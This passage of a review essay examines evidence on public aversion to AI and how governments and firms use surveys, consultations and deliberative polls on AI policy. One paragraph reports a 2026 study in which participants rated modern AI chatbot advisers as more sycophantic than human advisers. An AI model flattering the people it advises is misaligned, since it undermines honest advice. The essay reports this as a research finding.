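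|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Real stakes | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour as the outcome | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Richer material than text | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| Each person sees both options | 47 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Expert as the human | 355 | −0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first four rows concern realism, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Aversion is slightly smaller with real stakes and behavioural outcomes, but slightly larger in field settings and with richer material. A combined score for realism might reveal a trend too weak to see in any single row, but these rows give little reason to expect a strong one.

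The published tables also cannot rule out that realistic studies would find less resistance. Only 21 effects come from field settings, so the difference between field and other settings has a standard error of 0.14. If aversion disappeared in the field, the comparison would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The claim that aversion is "often an artifact" therefore goes well beyond the tables. The design effects in the last two rows are better supported, but they come from asking people a different question, not from a faulty method.

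Li and colleagues did find that acceptance of AI was 0.36 higher when participants could earn more by doing well (p < 0.001). Their analysis adjusted for other characteristics, while the table above compares one characteristic at a time. A quarter of their effects also came from studies with such incentives, compared with 12% for Zehnle and colleagues. This is decent evidence that people set aside some of their dislike of AI when it would cost them money, as it often would in everyday life.

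### Do people act on their dislike?

The meta-analyses seem to contradict one another most on behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but choose them or buy from them as if they were human. Li and colleagues report that, after adjustment, acceptance is 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "behaviour". Li and colleagues count both intentions to use AI and actual use as behavioural acceptance, and only seven of their 287 effects come from real-world settings. Gelbrich and colleagues separate intentions from actual behaviour, and find that the correlation with the agent being automated is −0.12 to −0.22 for intentions and −0.01 to −0.04 for behaviour. If people overstate their reluctance when they report intentions, as they can overstate their enthusiasm, both results could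 be right.

Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, concludes from the work of Gelbrich and Zehnle that automated agents' disadvantage is smaller than many assumed and lies mainly in emotions and perceptions. Zehnle and colleagues did find the most negative responses for feelings (−0.31) and the least negative for judgements of competence and performance (−0.11).

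Still, "as if they were human" is too strong. Only 92 of Gelbrich's 943 effects concern behaviour. For behaviour towards the firm, such as buying, the correlation is −0.014 with a standard error of 0.052, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.09. By a standard conversion, if 10% of customers buy from a human salesperson, between 7% and 13% would buy from an automated one, and a drop from 10% to 7% would matter to a retailer. The finding that purchases fell when a chatbot disclosed that it was not human also shows that customers sometimes act on their dislike.

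### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of why results differ. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's examples are predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. A patient might accept that an AI knows more medicine than any doctor and still want someone who treats the case as unique.

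To test this, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task needed personal treatment. The supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, gives the results with the studies split at the median of each rating. The last column is calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, assuming a bell curve.

| Type of task | Average d | 80% prediction interval | True effects that favour AI |
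|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 | about 72% |
| AI more capable, greater need for personal treatment | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 | about 18% |
| AI less capable, greater need for personal treatment | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 | about 25% |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 | about 22% |

As predicted, the average favours AI only in the first row. The pattern held when the researchers removed eight outliers and when they dropped the lower-quality half of the studies. This is an improvement on a single average, but the theory still predicts individual cases only loosely, since more than a quarter of the true effects in the first row would go against AI. The intervals look narrower than the one from Zehnle and colleagues partly because they cover 80% of cases instead of 95%. At 95%, the first row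 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9.

The bottom row is odd because aversion to AI is strongest for tasks where AI seems less capable and personal treatment isn't needed. If a need for personal treatment puts people off AI, aversion should be weaker without that need. The result does not contradict the theory, which predicts only that people will prefer humans when AI seems less capable, but it suggests that the effects of perceived capability and the need for personal treatment do not simply add together.

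The theory's claim about capability seems better supported than its claim about the need for personal treatment. When the researchers replaced the need for personal treatment with how emotional a task is, the averages were still about −0.5 when AI seemed less capable and slightly positive when it seemed more capable. Li and colleagues found that AI presented as more capable than humans gained 0.475, their largest effect, although only 21 of their effects involved such an AI.

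The main weakness is that coders, not participants, gave the ratings. A coder asked whether AI seems better than people at recommending a film is making nearly the same judgement as a participant asked which recommendation to trust, so some of the match between their answers may come from similar people answering similar questions. The coders also rated settings from studies going back to 2000, when participants would have had a much lower opinion of what computers could do. The tasks also differ in many ways besides the two the coders rated. A stronger test would randomly tell participants that the AI does better or worse than a human, and randomly make the advice personal or general.

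The meta-analyses are more consistent in finding that people respond more favourably when a human keeps control. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy, compared with −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 lower for AI that carries out decisions than for AI that only advises. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, which involved real money, far more people chose an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. Three different methods, including random assignment, give this result, so it is among the firmer findings in this literature.

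The studies disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that physical robots strengthen the preference for AI, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots (−0.83), though from only 13 effects. Gelbrich and colleagues, with 264 effects on robots, found that their disadvantage is mainly that they seem less warm and less human. They also found that a humanlike appearance helps robots and harms chatbots. This may be why Li and colleagues, who did not separate the two, found that human features reduce acceptance.

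### Older studies and current models

Most of this evidence is about technology that people no longer use. Qin's list of articles ends in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in late November of that year. Gelbrich and colleagues stopped searching for articles in June 2023. The latest articles in the data of Zehnle and colleagues are also from 2023, so their "2020–2025" category contains almost nothing about the chatbots people use now.

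Aversion shrank within that period. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for articles from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. For judgements of competence and performance, it rose from −0.31 to 0.02. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. Gelbrich and colleagues found an improvement for chatbots and algorithms but none for robots.

Familiarity and better technology could explain the decline in aversion, but the later experiments also used different tasks and questions. Once aversion was well known, many researchers looked for ways to reduce it, and each success added a result showing little preference either way or a preference for AI. The trend would be more convincing if someone had repeated the same experiment every few years.

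The trend also seems to conflict with the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, in which acceptance of AI decisions fell after ChatGPT's launch. But Swiss residents judged whether AI should make decisions such as granting a loan, while most of the experiments compare responses to an AI and a human doing the same job. People could come to think AI as competent as a human adviser and still object more strongly than before to letting it decide who gets a loan.

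In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a modern AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or with no advice. They rated the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. In the chat logs, the AI advisers shared more facts, stated an opinion more often and gave more reasons, which may explain the ratings.

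The two kinds of adviser gave different advice, so this was not a label experiment. It shows that people can prefer what a current model does in conversation, but not that they have stopped rating AI lower because it is AI. The human adviser was described as "another human", apparently not a professional. The older studies also found no aversion to AI when it was compared with non-experts.

Donations did not differ between the three groups. Human advice made no difference either, so a short conversation may have little influence on this decision. The result therefore doesn't show that people's high opinion of AI advice has no effect on what they do. A task in which advice normally changes people's choices would better test whether they follow AI more than humans.

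*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such a task, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets were less likely to rely on the algorithm too much or reject it too readily.

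Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI can produce this better judgement, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. The public also answered earlier, when they may have had less experience of AI.

Unlike most of the pooled studies, their design measures whether the advice deserved to be followed. An average preference for human advice is a problem if the AI is usually right, but sensible if it is often wrong. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs to know whether its doctors will accept the correct suggestions and reject the mistaken ones, and trust ratings don't measure this.

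## How do governments and AI companies use this evidence?

Governments and AI companies often have to make decisions about AI before anyone has run a study that fits the decision, so they rely on surveys and consultations about slightly different questions. Dreksler and colleagues argue that public opinion will affect both where AI policy should go and where it will go. Officials may cite the same percentage both as a reason for a decision and as a forecast of what voters or customers will put up with.

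### Police facial recognition in England and Wales

In January 2025 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, surveyed the public about police use of facial recognition software, which compares a face in an image with a database of faces. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) describes a good sample, with 9,676 people drawn at random from a panel recruited by home address and 3,920 giving usable answers. The margin of error after weighting is about 1.8 points. Overall, 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it.

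The Home Office then cited the result in its case for a new law. Its *Options assessment* (2025) cites the "two in three" figure in a paragraph on public confidence. In the *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the minister, "encouraged by the findings", wrote that people seemed to support police use "with the necessary safeguards". The Home Office told Parliament that it wanted a framework for using the technology "at significantly greater scale". In November 2026 it announced safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

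The survey probably supported this decision more than it caused it. The options assessment makes a mainly legal argument, that police rely on a patchwork of common law powers, statutes and codes, which leaves them unsure what they may do. The question that produced the 64% figure did not mention safeguards, expansion or a new law, and the Home Office suggests widening the survey later to cover the legal framework. Many respondents knew little about police use of facial recognition, since only 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about it.

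The same survey contains more useful results. Respondents read descriptions of particular uses and said whether each was always, usually, sometimes or never acceptable.

| Use by police | At least sometimes acceptable | Always or usually | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a suspect from an image after a crime | 97% | 81% | 36% |
| Scanning passers-by for suspects | 88% | 59% | 24% |
| Scanning passers-by for vulnerable people | 91% | 65% | 31% |
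| Photographing someone an officer has stopped | 84% | 50% | 17% |

A report could truthfully put acceptance of live scanning for suspects at 88%, 59% or 24%. The Home Office leads with 88%, which includes people who would allow scanning only to catch a murderer as well as those who would always allow it. Acceptance also depended on place, with 81% accepting scanning at airports and 37% on residential streets. Results like these could help legislators decide where police may use the technology.

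Support also varied with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trust them completely to 30% among those who do not trust them at all. Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use, but the survey reached only 207 of them, so percentages for this group have a margin of error of about seven points. National support is therefore weak evidence of support among the people police scan most often.

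Some objections do not depend on public opinion. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that facial recognition spread without any specific legislation. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, asks in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) for rules based on principles such as necessity. Whether scanning is necessary depends on what police could achieve by other means, which a survey of the public cannot establish.

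### A consultation on copyright

From December 2024 to February 2025 the UK government asked whether AI developers should be able to train models on copyrighted works. It offered four options and said it preferred the one that let developers use works unless the owners opted out. *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a little over 11,500 responses. Of the 10,112 submitted through the online form, 88% favoured requiring licences in all cases and 3% favoured the government's preferred option.

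TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported this as 3% of "the public" agreeing with the government. But the respondents chose to take part, and many worked in the creative industries. More than 3,000 used template answers that interested organisations had circulated. Self-selection is a bigger problem than the templates. If 3,000 template answers came through the form and all backed licences, removing them would lower support for licences only from 88% to about 83%. The remaining respondents still took part because they cared about the issue, so their views are weak evidence of what the average adult thinks.

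The consultation was still useful. It showed that most respondents from the creative industries strongly opposed the government's option, while most from the technology sector wanted an exception to copyright. About 80 officials read the responses and recorded the arguments as well as the totals.

The government had dropped its preference for the opt-out by the time it published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. The law firm Slaughter and May found this unsurprising in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), given the responses and the government's earlier admission that stating a preference had been a mistake. The volunteers who responded to the consultation seem to have influenced policy more than the Home Office's random sample did. That is reasonable, because a consultation exists to collect objections from the people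 a law would affect.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its AI models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and that the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

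The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, ranking them at random would score 50%. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much.

OpenAI's staff looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes, partly with automated methods. The company adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

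This is a good design for user research because ranking actual answers avoids the problems of agree–disagree statements, and OpenAI published the data for others to check. It is weaker as evidence of what people want the rules to be, because participants judged single answers, while a rule applies to everyone who uses the model. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety. It also did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless lists the exercise among the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how it behaves. That is a strong claim for an exercise with 1,000 English readers whose advice the company could decline.

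### Tracking surveys

Some official surveys are not tied to any one decision. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) is the fourth in a series that began in 2021. In the foreword, the minister promises that the findings will "continue to shape the government's approach" but doesn't link any result to a particular decision, so it is impossible to judge how much the findings influenced policy.

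The series usefully includes people who make very little use of digital technology. The researchers telephoned a smaller sample of them alongside 4,947 online interviews. In the online sample, 76% trusted academic researchers to act in their best interest, compared with 42% in the telephone sample. For social media companies, the figures were 33% and 6%. A department that read only the online results would overestimate how much people who are rarely online would trust a public service. DSIT now also runs a continuous survey of UK adults, which it describes as statistically representative.

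### Matching the evidence to the decision

| What the decision maker needs to know | Evidence that fits | Common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| How many people hold a view | A random sample, with several wordings | Calling consultation respondents "the public" |
| How many people will use a system | Measured use in a pilot or a similar service | Treating stated intentions as demand |
| What a design, label or rule will do | An experiment in the real setting | Asking people how they would react |
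| Whether the decision is legitimate | Informed deliberation, with affected groups heard | Citing willingness to use as consent |

The number of people who use AI in general is also a poor guide to how many will use a particular AI service. DSIT found that six in ten people had used a chatbot in the past three months. A council that wants tenants to report broken boilers to a chatbot can infer that many of them know how to use one, but not how many would choose it over the phone.

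The Home Office survey shows why it is difficult to ask people how they would react. When asked whether knowing about live facial recognition would affect their decision to enter an area, 67% said it would make no difference, 17% would consider staying away or spending less time there, 4% would avoid the area completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. These are guesses about a situation that many respondents had never knowingly faced. Police could instead measure the effect by choosing deployment days at random and comparing pedestrian counts on days with and without cameras.

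Willingness to use a system is easy to mistake for consent. Suppose 70% of patients say they would use an AI symptom checker, and a health service cites this as public approval for replacing the nurses who answer its phones. The patients agreed to an extra option, but nobody asked them or the nurses about removing the existing one.

### What "more regulation" leaves open

Polls on AI regulation often have good samples, but they raise a similar problem. The table shows four American polls from 2026, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

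| Poll | Subject of the question | Majority | Opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Government action to regulate AI | 65% too little | 8% too much |
| AP-NORC, September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support | 9% oppose |
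| Navigator Research, October | Amount of regulation | 66% want more | 12% want less |

AP-NORC's question is about speed, and someone could think AI is developing too fast without wanting a law. The other three questions are directly about rules, and their results point the same way. Annenberg found that even among people who expect AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% think the government has done too little. These polls are strong evidence against any claim that Americans want less regulation of AI.

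Polls that ask whether people want more AI regulation are weak evidence for any particular law. Suppose that 65 of 100 people want more regulation. Of these, 25 want licences for powerful models, 20 want companies to pay for the harm their systems cause, and 20 want protection for workers. Any of the three laws would have 65% support if each group accepted the others' proposals, but none would have more than 25% if each group wanted only its own. The poll would show 65% support for more regulation in both cases.

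It is also unclear who the public wants to enforce the rules. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, while Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts outside both government and the industry. Both could be true if the agency employed such experts, but legislators who each read only one of the polls might design different bodies. Questions about specific measures are more helpful. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that asked such questions and found strong support for a federal agency and a safety test designed by the government.

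Quinnipiac University at least mentioned a drawback, slower development, but did not tell respondents how much slower it would be or who would be worse off. People may also want things that conflict. AP-NORC found that about 80% consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half say the same of promoting innovation. At least about 30% must hold both views, and a strict law might force them to choose.

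These majorities also don't show how much priority people give to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% said establishing guardrails was important, but respondents can call any number of issues important. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though still behind inflation and the economy. A voter may want strict AI laws and still choose a candidate because of food prices. To measure priority, pollsters have to make respondents rank issues or divide a fixed budget between them.

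### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Researchers using deliberative methods give people time and information before asking what they think. In a deliberative poll, they survey a random sample, then repeat the survey after the participants have read balanced material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer, and writes recommendations.

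In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. An ordinary approval question would not have revealed that condition. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents over several weekends to write recommendations on AI for the European Union.

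Assemblies still have a sampling problem when members are selected at random. Organisers may send thousands of invitations, but they can choose only among the people who say yes. Giving up several weekends is a much greater commitment than answering a survey, so people with young children or weekend shifts are more likely to decline. Even if nobody declined, a vote among 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The reasons members give and the conditions they set are therefore more useful than the vote percentages.

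The briefing material can also bias participants. Organisers could check for this by giving randomly chosen groups briefings by different authors and comparing the results. People who have spent three weekends studying AI also no longer resemble the public. A government can therefore say that a varied group supported its policy after studying it, but it cannot promise that voters will support it.

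Interviews are another way to find out people's reasons. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI model interview 571 people in Germany about migration, and found that subgroups with similar attitudes thought about the subject in very different ways. The same could be true of attitudes to AI. One person may oppose a hospital chatbot because they worry about privacy, and another because it could replace a relative who works on reception. A change to the data policy would satisfy only the first. But using an AI interviewer to study attitudes to AI is risky, because people who distrust AI may refuse to talk to it.

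### Is acceptance the right aim?

Some organisations treat low acceptance mainly as an obstacle. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, warns in *What the UK thinks about AI* that without public support the government will struggle to carry out its plans for AI. It says that improving public attitudes is urgent, but so is building AI systems that deserve trust. An objection to this approach is that it treats resistance as a fault in the public. If a survey finds that people worry about facial recognition, a ministry can run a campaign to reassure them, whether or not they are right to worry.

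Measuring acceptance can help organisations avoid wasting money or causing harm. A diagnostic system doesn't help patients if doctors disregard it. Some harms also show up only in people's reactions. The Home Office found that ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, places where police use live facial recognition. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal that some people might stop going to a high street or a demonstration.

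Measuring acceptance can be useful or manipulative, depending largely on what an organisation is prepared to do about a bad result. The Home Office asked about particular places and offences, so its survey could justify limits on police. A typical TAM questionnaire gives an organisation fewer options. It shows that people who find a system useful intend to use it, and the usual recommendation is to make the system seem more useful. The model doesn't distinguish a good system that people misjudge from a bad one that they judge correctly, even though higher acceptance is beneficial in the first case and harmful in the second.

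Persuasion can work only where resistance comes from a mistaken belief, and even then it may not change behaviour. Humlum and Vestergaard corrected Danish workers' estimates of how much time ChatGPT would save them, and the workers used it no more than before. Other people resist because they understand the technology and expect to lose by it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway at all hours. His main worry about AI is losing jobs, including his own, so convincing him that the trucks work well would only give him more reason to oppose them.
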